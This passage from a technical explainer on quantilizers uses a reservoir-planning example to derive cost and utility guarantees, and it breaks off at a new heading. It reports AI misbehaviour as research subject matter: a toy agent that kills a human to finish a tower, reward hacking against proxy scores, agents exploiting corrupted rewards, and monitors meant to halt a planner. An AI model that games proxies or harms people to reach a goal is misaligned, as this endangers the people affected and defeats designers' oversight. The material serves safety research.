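In some problems no value of q works, because a plan can only score well by doing harm. Suppose the operators want an electricity output that the river can deliver only through releases that undermine the bank. With a small q, the quantilizer selects harmful schedules, and with a large q it mostly selects schedules that miss the target. The bound still holds, but fixing the problem requires a better score or a different target.

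This happens whenever most of the plans that succeed are harmful, even if harm isn't strictly necessary. *The murderous shortcut*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with an agent that builds a tower of toy bricks next to a clumsy human. Under the base distribution, at each step the agent places a sound brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly one with probability 1/4, and otherwise almost always does nothing. With probability 10⁻²⁰, it kills the human and places a brick. The human knocks the tower over if the agent uses any wobbly bricks while he is alive, so killing him roughly doubles the number of moves that work at every later step.

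Suppose the agent picks at random, in proportion to the base distribution, among the plans that complete the tower. If the tower has 75 bricks and must go up in 75 steps, the agent is more than 99% likely to kill the human, even though the score is always correct about whether the tower gets built and killing is extremely rare under the base distribution. Only about one random sequence in 10⁴² completes the tower, so the agent is a quantilizer with a q of about 10⁻⁴², and its cap allows a rare plan to become about 10⁴² times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

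In another version of the game, wobbly bricks do no harm and killing the human gives the agent no extra moves. For a 75-brick tower, q is about 3 × 10⁻²³, so the cap is still far too loose to rule out a killing. But the chance that the agent kills the human is only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, because a plan that includes a killing is hardly more likely to succeed than one that doesn't.

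## How much of the predicted benefit is real?

A quantilizer can satisfy the cost bound without being useful. If the reservoir simulator's scores were unrelated to electricity generation, a 0.1-quantilizer would generate no more power than the operators on average, and its expected cost would still be at most ten times theirs. To promise a benefit, designers need to know something about how accurate the scores are, and a limit on the average overestimate under γ is enough.

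### From predicted utility to a guarantee

Let o(a) be the overestimate of action a, meaning the amount by which Û(a) exceeds U(a), or zero if it doesn't. Let η be the average of o(a) over actions drawn from γ. Then:

1. U(a) ≥ Û(a) − o(a), for every action a
2. Average of U under Q ≥ average of Û under Q − average of o under Q
3. Average of o under Q ≤ η/q

The third line is the cost bound again. An overestimate is a non-negative function of the action, so the proof works with o in place of c. Combining the last two lines gives the guarantee:

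true utility under Q ≥ predicted utility under Q − η/q

The designers can calculate the predicted utility from the model, but not η, which depends on the real world. Carey's k/q result is the special case in which the scores omit only losses. Here the model may also underrate some actions, which can only make the true utility higher than the guarantee.

The faulty reservoir simulator overestimates the benefit of 20 schedules in 10,000 by 100 each, so the average overestimate, η, is 0.2. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the deduction for this error, η/q, from 2 to 20. The guaranteed benefit therefore improves only if the predicted benefit rises by more than 18.

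### Choosing q

Suppose η = 0.5 and the top 10% of plans have an average predicted utility of 18. The guarantee for a 0.1-quantilizer is then 18 − 0.5/0.1 = 13. If the top 1% average 20, the guarantee for a 0.01-quantilizer is 20 − 0.5/0.01 = −30. Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% therefore raises predicted utility by 2 but lowers guaranteed utility by 43.

If the scores are normally distributed, those two averages imply a mean of 14.1 and a standard deviation of 2.2, which gives the guarantee at any other q:

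| q | Average predicted utility | Deduction η/q | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| 0.5 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 14.9 |
| 0.34 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 15.0 |
| 0.2 | 17.2 | 2.5 | 14.7 |
| 0.1 | 18.0 | 5.0 | 13.0 |
| 0.01 | 20.0 | 50 | −30 |

The 0.1-quantilizer has a worse guarantee than plain imitation (q = 1), and the best guarantee comes from drawing from about the top third.

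A simple rule finds the best q. Start with the highest-scoring plans and add the others in order. At each point, the guarantee G satisfies:

q × G = (predicted utilities in the top fraction, each weighted by its probability under γ, added up) − η

The deduction η is the same however many plans are in the top fraction, so each plan's share of it shrinks as more are included. Adding a plan raises the guaranteed value G if the plan's predicted utility is above G and lowers it if it is below. The designer should therefore keep adding plans until the next one's predicted utility equals G. In the example, that happens at a score of 15.0. If even the lowest-scoring plan is above G when it is the only one left to add, the best choice is q = 1.

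The best q is smaller when the model is more accurate. If η were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the best q would be about 0.054 and the guarantee would be 17.7.

Even with a guarantee of 15.0, the quantilizer may not beat the operators. The model predicts an average of 14.1 for them, but their true average could be above 15.0 if the model underrates some of what they do. The designers should compare the guarantee with the operators' actual record.

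The rule is also cautious, because it allows for the case where every overestimate is among the selected plans. In the earlier example with normal errors, where true utility and error both had a standard deviation of 1, η is 0.40. The best guarantee is 0.37, at a q of about 0.4, but true utility averages 0.68 at that q and 1.88 at q = 0.01. A designer who was sure that the errors were normal and independent of true utility would choose a much smaller q than the rule recommends.

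### Quantilizing as a reply to an adversary

In a second account of quantilizers, Taylor treated the choice of a plan as a game. The agent sees Û and chooses a probability distribution over plans. An adversary then chooses the true utilities, subject only to a limit on the average size of the model's error under γ. Underestimates would help the agent, so the adversary makes every error an overestimate and the average error as large as the limit allows. Taylor proved that the agent's best strategy is a q-quantilizer for some q.

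The rule for choosing q implies that no strategy can guarantee more than the quantilizer with the best q. Let τ be the quantilizer's best guarantee, 15.0 in the example. The adversary can set the true utility of every plan that scores above τ to exactly τ and leave the others as predicted. The average overestimate is then the average amount by which scores exceed τ, where plans scoring below τ count as zero excess. At the best q this average equals η, the most the adversary is allowed. No plan is then worth more than τ, so no strategy can achieve more than τ.

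A maximizer does far worse against the same adversary. If its chosen plan has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, the adversary can put the whole allowance on that plan and make it 5,000 worse than predicted.

Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, which is worth zero. The agent should act only if the guarantee is positive, so in the example, an agent limited to a 0.01-quantilizer should do nothing.

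The analysis assumes an adversary because the designers don't know where the model's errors are, not because anyone places them on purpose. The case for quantilizing depends on how little the designers know. *AISC team report* (2023), from a project on the foundations of this kind of restrained optimization, notes that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about true utility should simply maximize expected utility. If the designers knew how both the errors and the true utilities were distributed, they could work out the best percentile of the ranking and choose the plan there instead of drawing one at random. But small mistakes about the distributions can change that percentile a lot.

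Taylor's result doesn't show that quantilizing is best in general, because almost any way of restraining an optimizer is the best reply to some adversary. Quantilizing is best if the designers know only a limit on the average error under γ.

### What other knowledge about the errors is worth

Alex Appel (Diffractor) restated Taylor's result in terms of infrafunctions. An infrafunction is a set of possible utility functions, together with the rule that the agent values each random mix of plans by the lowest expected utility any function in the set assigns to it. If the set contains every function whose average distance from Û under γ is at most ε, the best mix is the one a quantilizer uses.

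This answers an old objection to agents that choose at random. With a single utility function, a random mix is optimal only if every plan in it is optimal, so an agent that could rewrite itself would have no reason to keep the randomness and usually a reason to remove it. With Appel's set, some function puts the whole error on any single plan the agent might commit to, so the agent gives that plan a low value and has a reason to keep choosing at random. But the argument assumes that the limit ε is already known, and obtaining a trustworthy one may be the hardest part.

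Appel also considered other limits on the error. Suppose the designers know that the average of |Û − U|ᵖ under γ is at most εᵖ. According to *Infrafunctions Proofs*, the best distribution gives each plan a probability proportional to:

γ(a) × max(Û(a) − b, 0)ᵖ⁻¹

Here b is a threshold that depends on ε. As p approaches 1, every plan above the threshold gets the same boost, which is quantilization. At p = 2, a plan's boost is proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. At p = ∞, the error is at most ε everywhere, and the agent can maximize among plans with nonzero probability under γ. The proof of the worst-case loss is standard, but Appel calls the derivation of the best distribution rigorous only by the standards of physics.

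Knowing the average squared error can greatly improve the guarantee. If the root-mean-square error under γ is ε, a q-quantilizer loses at most ε/√q. With ε = 1 in the running example, the guarantee is 18 − 3.2 = 14.8 at q = 0.1, and 20 − 10 = 10 at q = 0.01, instead of −30. The improvement comes from ruling out very large errors on rare plans. The reservoir simulator makes such errors, so knowing its squared error helps less. Its root-mean-square error is 4.5, which gives a deduction of 45 at q = 0.01, compared with 20 from η/q. Both limits are valid, so a designer who knows both can use the smaller deduction.

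Huang and colleagues arrive at the p = 2 rule for choosing among a language model's responses, and prove that a loss of this kind is unavoidable. Let C be the ratio of a comparison policy's probabilities to the base model's, averaged over the comparison policy's own responses. For a q-quantilizer, C is 1/q. For any C of 16 or more that a policy can reach, every method of picking a response falls short of a comparison policy by at least a quarter of ε√C in some case.

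A designer might instead know the correlation r between predicted and true utility under γ. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a lower limit on the improvement in true utility over a reference policy, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the size of the penalty it requires. For a quantilizer that makes a single decision, true utility is sure to improve on γ if:

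predicted improvement over γ > σ × √(1 − r²) × √(1/q − 1)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores under γ. If the scores are normally distributed, the condition requires a correlation above 0.81 at q = 0.1, above 0.963 at q = 0.01 and above 0.994 at q = 0.001. These thresholds are much less strict than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, which requires a correlation of 0.99995 before selecting the top 1%.

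Knowing only the range of the errors helps little. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that if all the errors lie in an interval of width M, the average error can change by at most M × √(KL/2) when an agent moves away from its base policy. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of about 2.3 from its base policy, so the limit is 1.07M. This is no help, because the average of errors in an interval of width M can't change by more than M anyway. The paper also points out that such a limit doesn't guarantee any improvement at the task.

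### Setting the strength of optimization from measured accuracy

Jeremy Gillen proposed in January 2023 that an agent should choose how strongly to optimize based on what it knows about the accuracy of its goal. The proposal relies on a generalization bound, an upper limit on a model's average error on new data from a given distribution. Developers can obtain one by testing the model on examples it wasn't trained on.

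Gillen's agent starts with a probability distribution over each policy's utility instead of a single score. Log loss is high when this distribution gives the true utility a low probability, and the generalization bound limits the average log loss under γ. If we add a constant to make the loss non-negative, the usual argument shows that the average loss rises by a factor of at most 1/q when the agent moves away from γ. The agent then picks the distribution over policies with the highest worst-case utility across all utility functions consistent with that limit.

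Unlike Taylor's assumption, Gillen's doesn't always lead to a quantilizer. If the utility estimates are too uncertain at the very top of the ranking, Gillen's agent leaves out the highest-scoring policies as well as the low-scoring ones. A quantilizer gives the highest-scoring policies as much probability as the cap allows, even if its designers have good reason to distrust those scores.

Both approaches work less well if the limit on the error is loose. Gillen mentions a theoretical bound of about 16% for an image classifier whose estimated error was 1.8%. In the running example, overstating η tenfold, at 0.5 instead of 0.05, would lower the guarantee from 17.7 to 15.0 and raise the recommended q from 0.054 to 0.34.

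Gillen has since written that most of his work from before mid-2023 doesn't reflect his current views on how difficult alignment is. The mathematics doesn't depend on those views, and his later post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025) still compares quantilizers to methods that keep a statistical model from overfitting. He writes that quantilizers can sometimes be seen as maximizing actual expected utility, with an allowance for errors in the utility function.

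Designers who can measure true utility on a sample of plans can look for the best setting directly, without assuming the worst case. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) does this for best-of-n sampling. Its method, HedgeTune, takes a set of responses with both predicted and true scores and finds the n at which the average true score stops rising. If selecting for higher predicted scores always lowers the average true score, the best setting is the base model itself.

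The method relies on a theorem that the average true score has at most one peak or trough as n increases. The theorem requires a further condition on how true quality varies along the ranking. Suppose that responses are worth 1 if they rank between the 65th and 75th percentiles or in the top thousandth, and 0 otherwise. The average true score then peaks at n = 3, bottoms out near n = 20 and rises again towards 1. A designer should therefore check a wide range of settings. Checking strict settings takes a lot of data, because few sampled responses rank high enough to be informative.

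*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some theoretical support for limiting optimization. It shows that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy for the true reward will cause a catastrophe, unless the designers convey an astronomical amount of information about that reward. But however little they convey, some proxy exists that lets a sufficiently restrained agent outperform the status quo. The designers still have to find that proxy and the right degree of restraint.

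### When the model also misses benefits

The η/q guarantee holds even if the model underestimates some plans, because η measures only overestimates. Carey makes a weaker assumption. His k limits how far true utility falls short of predicted utility on average under γ, so underestimates of some plans can offset overestimates of others.

If the scores can understate a plan's benefits by any amount, a small k doesn't limit how far a quantilizer's true utility can fall below its predicted utility. Suppose that every plan in the top tenth is worse than predicted by L, and every other plan is better than predicted by L/9. The average error under γ is zero, so k can be zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer's true utility is L below its predicted utility, and L can be arbitrarily large.

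Carey proves that the same is true of every strategy except exact imitation. Suppose γ gives two plans a probability of 50% each, and the agent picks the first one 60% of the time. A hidden loss of L on the first plan and a hidden benefit of L on the second cancel out under γ, but the agent loses 0.2L on average. Any departure from γ makes some plans more likely and others less likely, so the result can be arbitrarily bad if the more likely plans have hidden losses and the less likely ones have hidden benefits.

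In this case, imitation therefore has the best guarantee, which is the average predicted utility under γ minus k. An imitator doesn't use the model to choose anything, so this guarantee only restates what the designers already assumed about the operators.

Carey also considers the opposite case, in which missed benefits can be any size but no plan is more than c worse than predicted. The best guarantee then comes from either maximizing or imitating. In the running example, if c is 3 and the highest-scoring plan has a predicted utility of 22, a maximizer is guaranteed 19. A 0.1-quantilizer is guaranteed only 15, because every plan in its top fraction could be 3 worse than predicted while the plans it discards have large hidden benefits. An imitator is guaranteed 14.1 − k. The limit c must hold for every plan the maximizer might choose, including plans no operator has ever tried.

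The difference between k and η matters when designers test a model. Suppose a simulator overrates half the plans by 10 and underrates the other half by 10. Its average prediction matches the average outcome, so comparing only the averages would reveal no error. But η is 5, so a 0.1-quantilizer is guaranteed only its predicted utility minus 50.

To estimate η, the designers have to compare each plan's predicted benefit with its outcome. But a single run can, by chance, turn out worse than the plan's expected value, even if the model predicted that value exactly. If outcomes vary around a perfect prediction with a standard deviation of 1, for example, the average shortfall is 0.4 although η is zero. On average, this comparison therefore overstates η. The resulting guarantee still holds but is weaker than it needs to be, since an extra 0.4 lowers a 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee by 4. Running each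 plan several times and averaging the outcomes reduces the overstatement.

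## What if the base distribution's harm was measured in the model, or under other conditions?

To calculate the cost bound, designers need a figure for the base cost. They can estimate it from a model or from the operators' records, but either estimate may be too low.

### Estimating the base cost with a model

Let ĉ(a) be a model's estimate of the cost c(a), and write E_γ and E_Q for averages over the actions of the base distribution and of the quantilizer. Then:

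1. c(a) ≤ ĉ(a) + |c(a) − ĉ(a)|, for every action a
2. E_γ[c] ≤ E_γ[ĉ] + E_γ|c − ĉ|, averaging over γ
3. E_Q[c] ≤ (E_γ[ĉ] + E_γ|c − ĉ|)/q, by the cost bound

The designers can calculate E_γ[ĉ] by running the model. The other term, the average error, compares the model with the world, so simulation alone can't measure it. For the faulty reservoir simulator, the estimated cost is zero and the average error is 0.2. The bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore (0 + 0.2)/0.1 = 2, all of it from the error term.

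If the ranking were unrelated to riverbanks, an estimate of zero would be wrong by only 0.2. But the simulator's missing equation distorts both the ranking and the estimate, so the error is 2 at q = 0.1 and 20 at q = 0.01.

A separate model with different blind spots can help. Suppose engineers build a second simulator that does include riverbanks. It predicts a collapse for 30 schedules, 15 of which are truly harmful, and misses the other five harmful ones. Its average estimated cost is 0.3 and its average error is 0.2, so the limit at q = 0.1 is 5. This is looser than the true limit of 2, partly because each false alarm counts twice, once in the estimate and once in the error. Only missed harm can make an estimate too low, so the designers may replace the error term with the average missed harm of 0.05, which lowers the limit to 3.5.

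The engineers gain more by using the second simulator to rank the 30 suspect schedules last. The top tenth then contains at most five harmful schedules out of 1,000, so the expected cost is at most 0.5. The general rule is:

E_Q[c] ≤ E_Q[ĉ] + (average missed harm under γ)/q

This version averages the estimate over the quantilizer's own plans, for which the second simulator predicts no harm. The designers still need a figure for the missed harm, which they can get only from real-world data.

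### Proofs that hold relative to a model

A mathematical proof that a system is safe in a model has the same limitation. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues introduced "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

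Suppose the specification for the reservoir allows no schedule more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing a bank. With the faulty simulator as its world model, the verifier could prove that all 10,000 schedules comply. The proof would be valid, but twenty of the schedules would still collapse a bank on the real river.

A quantilizer's probability cap limits the damage from this gap. Let d(a) be the amount by which plan a's chance of harm in the world exceeds its chance in the model, or zero if it doesn't. If every plan in the top fraction has a certificate that its chance of harm in the model is at most δ, then:

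chance of harm under Q ≤ δ + E_γ[d]/q

If δ is 1 in 1,000 and d averages 1 in 10,000 under γ, a 0.1-quantilizer does harm at most 1 time in 500. The certificate covers only the harms that the model includes, so the quantilizer relies on the cap to limit the rest. A maximizer with the same certificates has no cap, and the whole average of d could come from the one plan it chooses.

Dalrymple also launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies such guarantees.

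Dalrymple later cancelled a competition to fund a team that would have developed specialised AI for the programme, explaining in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. Programme director Nora Ammann reports in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million for that work went into tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

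The next demonstrations will mostly concern software. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. The first-round projects continue. In one, a team is modelling drug companies' supply chains, and it began by interviewing more than 80 people who work in them. The programme ends in late 2027.

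Software suits this kind of proof because a verifier can work from the code itself, whereas nobody has a complete description of a riverbank or a supply chain. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof of correctness, which held up when testers attacked it on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But a proof about code usually assumes that the hardware works as described, and her list of later targets includes software verified against models of its hardware.

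Ammann acknowledges that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The programme also plans monitors that check during operation whether observations fit the model of the environment. At the reservoir, a monitor could compare measured water levels with simulated ones and stop the planner when they diverge. The monitor would prevent a collapse only if a weakening bank affected the water level before the bank gave way.

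### Counting harm in the world

The designers can avoid model error by counting how often draws from γ do harm. If n independent draws are all harmless, the chance of harm per draw is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because, if each draw has chance p of doing harm, all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n and lower when p is larger.

A quantilizer can multiply the base distribution's chance of harm by up to 1/q, so after n harmless draws from the base distribution, the upper limit on the quantilizer's chance of harm is 3/(n × q). To hold a 0.01-quantilizer to one harm in 1,000, the designers must show that at most one in 100,000 draws from the base distribution is harmful, which takes about 300,000 harmless draws. The table gives the number of draws needed for other targets.

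| q | At most 1 harm in 100 | At most 1 harm in 1,000 | At most 1 harm in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.01 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

The operators of a single reservoir can't collect this many observations, because they choose only one schedule a season. After thirty harmless seasons, they can conclude only that the chance of a collapse is below about 10%, and a 0.1-quantilizer multiplies that limit by ten, to 100%. The true chance is 1 in 500, and at that rate thirty seasons pass without a collapse 94% of the time.

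Pooling the records of 100 similar reservoirs would give 3,000 draws and, on average, six collapses. That would put the base chance of collapse below about 0.39%, and so a 0.1-quantilizer's chance below 3.9%, which isn't far above the 2% that the worst ranking would produce. But pooling works only if the other reservoirs have similar banks and their operators choose schedules in a similar way.

Collections of human demonstrations can also be too small. The largest of the three that Carey used has 3,835 runs, and even if every run were harmless, a 0.01-quantilizer could still do harm up to 7.8% of the time. His theorems assume the limit k on the average hidden loss, so the designers have to establish it themselves.

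The test is also hard to pass. A base distribution whose true rate of harm is one in 100,000 draws has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 draws without harm. To have a 90% chance of passing, a base distribution needs a true rate of about one in 2.8 million or lower.

Passing doesn't measure the size of the harm. If no harm can cost more than M, 3M/n is a limit on the base cost. Without such a maximum, harmless draws put no limit on the base cost. A disaster with a probability of one in a million and a cost of a billion adds 1,000 to the base cost, yet 300,000 draws would miss it 74% of the time. The count also leaves out harm that appears later, such as when a bank weakens this season and collapses in ten years.

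Designers would need fewer draws if they tested the quantilizer itself. About 3,000 harmless draws from a 0.01-quantilizer would show that it does harm less than once in 1,000 draws. Showing this through the base distribution would take a hundred times as many. But designers would have to let an unproven agent act in the world, and the result would apply only to the ranking they tested, so they would have to repeat the test after retraining the world model or changing the goal. A measurement of the base distribution applies to every ranking, and the operators may already have made most of the draws in the course of their work.

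A good simulator doesn't reduce the number of draws needed to rule out rare, unforeseen harm. To show that it doesn't miss such harm, the designers have to compare its predictions with real outcomes. After n comparisons without a missed harm, the chance of one in the next comparison could still be about 3/n.

### When the operators knew something the agent doesn't

Long and accurate records can still give the wrong base cost. Suppose the reservoir's operators choose between a slow and a fast release each morning. A fast release generates more electricity but hurts anyone in the river downstream, at a cost of 1. The operators can see the river and release fast only when nobody is in it, which is on 10% of days, so they never hurt anyone.

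The planner has the operators' logs but can't observe the river. In the logs, 10% of releases are fast and the recorded harm is zero. The fast release has the higher predicted utility and a base probability of exactly 10%, so a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it every day. These releases hurt someone on 90% of days, even though the bound calculated from the logs, ten times the recorded harm, is zero.

The designers used the wrong base cost. The planner can't look at the river, so the base cost should be the cost of drawing from γ without looking. These draws produce a fast release on 10% of days, and on 90% of those days someone is in the river, so the base cost is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Ten times that is 0.9, which equals the quantilizer's expected cost, so the bound holds.

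In general, let s be the situation that the operators see, P(s) its probability, π(a|s) the probability that they take action a in it, and c(a, s) the resulting cost. The two averages, with sums over both s and a, are:

- recorded cost = Σ P(s) × π(a|s) × c(a, s)
- cost of blind draws = Σ P(s) × γ(a) × c(a, s)

The harm in the operators' records differs from the harm of blind draws whenever the operators adapt their actions to some factor s that affects the harm. Competent operators do this to avoid harm, so their records tend to understate the harm of drawing actions without regard to s. Statisticians call s a hidden confounder because it influences both the action and the outcome but is missing from the data.

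Setting q = 1, so that the planner just imitates the logs, doesn't solve the problem. The planner would release fast on a random 10% of days and hurt someone on 9% of all days, whereas the operators never hurt anyone. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning* describes the same difficulty for self-driving cars.

In that 2022 paper's example, human drivers who know the weather forecast slow down for ice they can't see. A driving policy that learns from their data without the forecast can't tell when to slow down.

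The best remedy is to give the planner the missing information. If a camera shows it whether anyone is in the river, the designers can use a separate base distribution for each situation. The operators never release fast when someone is in the river, so in that situation the fast release has a base probability of zero and the quantilizer can't choose it. The bound then applies within each situation. When someone is in the river, the base distribution's expected harm is zero, so the bound of ten times that harm is also zero.

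If the planner can't have a camera, it may be able to infer what the operators saw. *A Unifying Framework for Causal Imitation Learning* (2025) separates hidden variables that the expert can observe from those that the expert can't. It shows that the history of a run can carry information about what the expert observed, so an imitator that uses the history can mimic the expert more accurately. For example, if clear days at the reservoir tend to come in a row, a fast release yesterday suggests a clear river today. But this works only while the operators are making the releases, because a fast release that the planner itself chose yesterday is no evidence that the river was clear.

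The planner could also hand some decisions back to people. In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues study systems that decide when to act and when to defer to a human expert who has information the system lacks. A planner that decided when to defer from recorded harm alone would never defer, because no fast release in the logs ever hurt anyone. Requiring an operator to look at the river before every fast release would work, but it would take up the operator's time.

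Designers can sometimes measure the harm from blind draws without hurting anyone. Each morning, the planner draws a release from γ but doesn't carry it out, and an operator notes whether it would have hurt someone. If 9% of draws are harmful, thirty days of draws would include at least one harmful one with a probability of about 94%. The operator must be able to recognise the harm in advance, so the method would work for people in the river but not for a problem with the riverbank that nobody suspects.

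### When conditions change

The base cost also depends on the weather, the state of the banks and how many people live downstream. Suppose the reservoir's base cost of 0.2 was measured over a period when one season in ten was wet, and all the damage happened in wet seasons. If three seasons in ten are now wet, the average cost of draws from the same γ rises to 0.6. The limit on a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost then rises from 2 to 6.

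If no situation has become more than r times as common as in the records, each action's expected cost has risen by a factor of at most r, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most r/q times the old expected cost of blind draws. This assumes that an action still does the same damage in the same situation. There is no limit if something new appears, such as a campsite on a stretch of river that used to be empty, because r is then infinite.

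After any such change, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is still at most ten times the expected cost of sampling directly from γ under the new conditions. This may not be very reassuring, because γ describes habits that the operators formed in a drier climate. The operators would probably change those habits as the damage increased, but a base distribution fitted to old logs stays the same.

### When people react to the agent

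People may respond differently to an AI system than to a human who takes the same action. Suppose the operators now sound a warning before every fast release and no longer check the river. They release fast on 10% of days, and 1% of those releases hurt someone. The base cost is 0.001 a day, so the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer is 0.01. If people take an automated warning less seriously, so that 5% of fast releases hurt someone, the base cost for the planner is 0.005 and its limit is 0.05.

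The designers could find the right figure by running the planner openly at q = 1, where it draws from γ without selecting anything. This measures the base distribution's harm given the planner's own information, today's conditions and people's actual reactions to the planner. The trial does some harm, and it needs as many draws as any other measurement of a rare event.

Even this trial can be misleading if people react to how often the agent does something. At q = 1, the planner makes a fast release about once every ten days, but at q = 0.1 it makes one every day. People who hear a warning every morning may start to ignore it. If someone then gets hurt on 20% of days, the expected cost is 0.2, four times the limit of 0.05. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the cost of a fast release now depends on the quantilizer's own probabilities. The designers could instead lower q in stages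 and measure the harm again at each one. Halving q at most doubles the limit on how often the planner takes any action, so the designers have a chance to notice a change in people's behaviour before it becomes severe.

### When large harms and benefits cancel out

The base distribution can have a high expected harm even when records show a harmless average outcome. Suppose 2% of the reservoir's schedules prevent a flood (a benefit of 100), 2% cause one (a loss of 100), and the rest have no effect. The operators' average result is zero, so their schedules look harmless. But the expected harm, counted without the benefits, is 2. If a 0.1-quantilizer's ranking puts the harmful schedules first and the beneficial ones last, it causes a flood 20% of the time and never prevents one. Its average result is −20, the largest loss the bound allows.

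Taylor worried that this might be true of ordinary actions in general. Small choices can have large and distant consequences, so most ordinary actions might turn out either very good or very bad, and a superintelligence might be able to predict which.

Suppose every schedule eventually makes the world either 1,000 better or 1,000 worse than doing nothing, with equal probability under γ. If cost is the shortfall from doing nothing, the expected cost under γ is 500. The bound then limits a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost to 5,000. No schedule costs more than 1,000, so the bound doesn't exclude even a ranking that puts only harmful schedules in the top tenth. If the ranking is unrelated to these distant effects, the quantilizer does no better or worse on average than doing nothing, and the same is true of the operators. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice.

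Designers can solve the problem for local effects by recording harms separately from benefits. They can't do this for distant effects, which nobody can trace, but they can define cost more narrowly, for example as injuries and property damage in the valley within a year of the release. They can estimate that base cost from records, and the bound then applies only to those harms. MIRI mentions a related idea of Taylor's called "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which designers require the agent to have a low impact only within a restricted domain they specify.

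## What changes when the model predicts where a sequence of actions leads?

Over many steps, the bound holds under a wrong model only if the probability cap applies to the whole run. A quantilizer can do this by drawing one policy at the start and following it to the end. If it draws again at every step, the cap can loosen exponentially with the number of steps. If designers instead limit how much time it spends in each state, they need a correct model to know whether it stays within the limit.

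### Drawing one policy for the whole run

Carey points out that in a task with many steps, the "action" in the theory has to be a whole policy. A reservoir policy, for example, sets how much water to release for every combination of week, water level and forecast. The base distribution γ is a distribution over policies, such as the habits of different operators, weighted by how common they are. The planner uses its simulator to predict each policy's results over a season, draws one policy from the top fraction q, and keeps to it.

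The one-step proof still applies when policies replace actions, so the bound holds whatever the simulator predicts. The cost c is now the expected harm of following a policy for a season on the real river, including harm from chains of events that the simulator gets wrong.

Designers who know only how often the operators choose each release in each situation can still build a distribution over policies. They can use those frequencies to draw a release for every possible situation in advance, and each set of draws is one policy. This works because an operator who flips a coin every week behaves just like one who flips all the coins before the season and follows the resulting plan.

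The choice of γ matters as much as it does for single actions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that observe a false reward in some states. If one such state is easy to reach, many policies collect the false reward, and drawing at random from the high-scoring policies gives little protection. The paper's quantilizing agent therefore favours policies that collect their reward from many states. Randomizing individual actions doesn't solve the problem. In one of the paper's examples, most actions lead to the same state, so agents that randomize their actions spend nearly all their time there, however random they are.

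To keep its bound, a quantilizer must also follow its original policy to the end, even if, halfway through the season, the simulator ranks the rest of that policy near the bottom. If a 0.1-quantilizer redraws the rest of its policy once, each part of the run can be up to ten times as likely as under γ, so the whole run can be up to 100 times as likely. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) discusses a similar conflict for agents that judge a policy by a quantile of its outcomes, such as the median. The best policy at the start may contain a continuation that is no longer the best one when the agent gets there. Decision theorists call it resolute choice when an agent sticks to its original policy anyway.

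### Drawing again at every step

Taylor illustrated the difference with two independent games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and gains that much utility. All numbers are equally likely under γ. Suppose q is 1/8.

- An agent that quantilizes the pair of games draws from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5.
- An agent that quantilizes each game separately draws both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1.

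Now suppose that harm occurs only if both numbers are at least 0.875. Under γ, the probability of harm is 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. The agent that treats the games separately causes the harm every time, so its expected cost is 64 times the base cost. The agent that treats them as a pair causes it one time in eight, so its expected cost is 8 times the base cost, exactly the 1/q limit.

An agent that quantilizes each of T steps separately can make a sequence of actions (1/q)^T times as likely as it was under γ. For 100 steps at q = 0.01, the factor is 10²⁰⁰, so the bound is useless.

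Separate draws are tempting because they allow much more optimization. Suppose the outputs of 52 weekly releases are independent and normally distributed under γ, each with a standard deviation of 1. A 0.1-quantilizer that draws a new release every week raises the season's expected total by about 91. Drawing a single plan for the season raises it by only 12.7, but caps the expected cost at 10 times its value under γ, instead of 10⁵² times.

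The designers could keep weekly draws and cap the season at 10 by using a weekly q of 0.1^(1/52), or about 0.957. The planner would then avoid only the worst 4.3% of releases each week, and the season's total would rise by about 5.0. A single draw for the season makes better use of the same cap, because a plan that is good overall can include a mediocre week.

The multiplication also happens if designers refit γ to logs that include the planner's own choices. After three rounds at q = 0.1, an action can be 1,000 times as likely as it was among the original operators. *Recursive Quantilizers II* describes the same problem in a design where each quantilizer's output supplies the base distribution and the scoring rule for later ones. With enough rounds, the limit on the chance of catastrophe disappears. The post suggests that each round might get better at detecting catastrophes, so that later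 rounds add less and less risk, but it offers no way to show that the improvement would be large enough.

### When the harm is in the pattern

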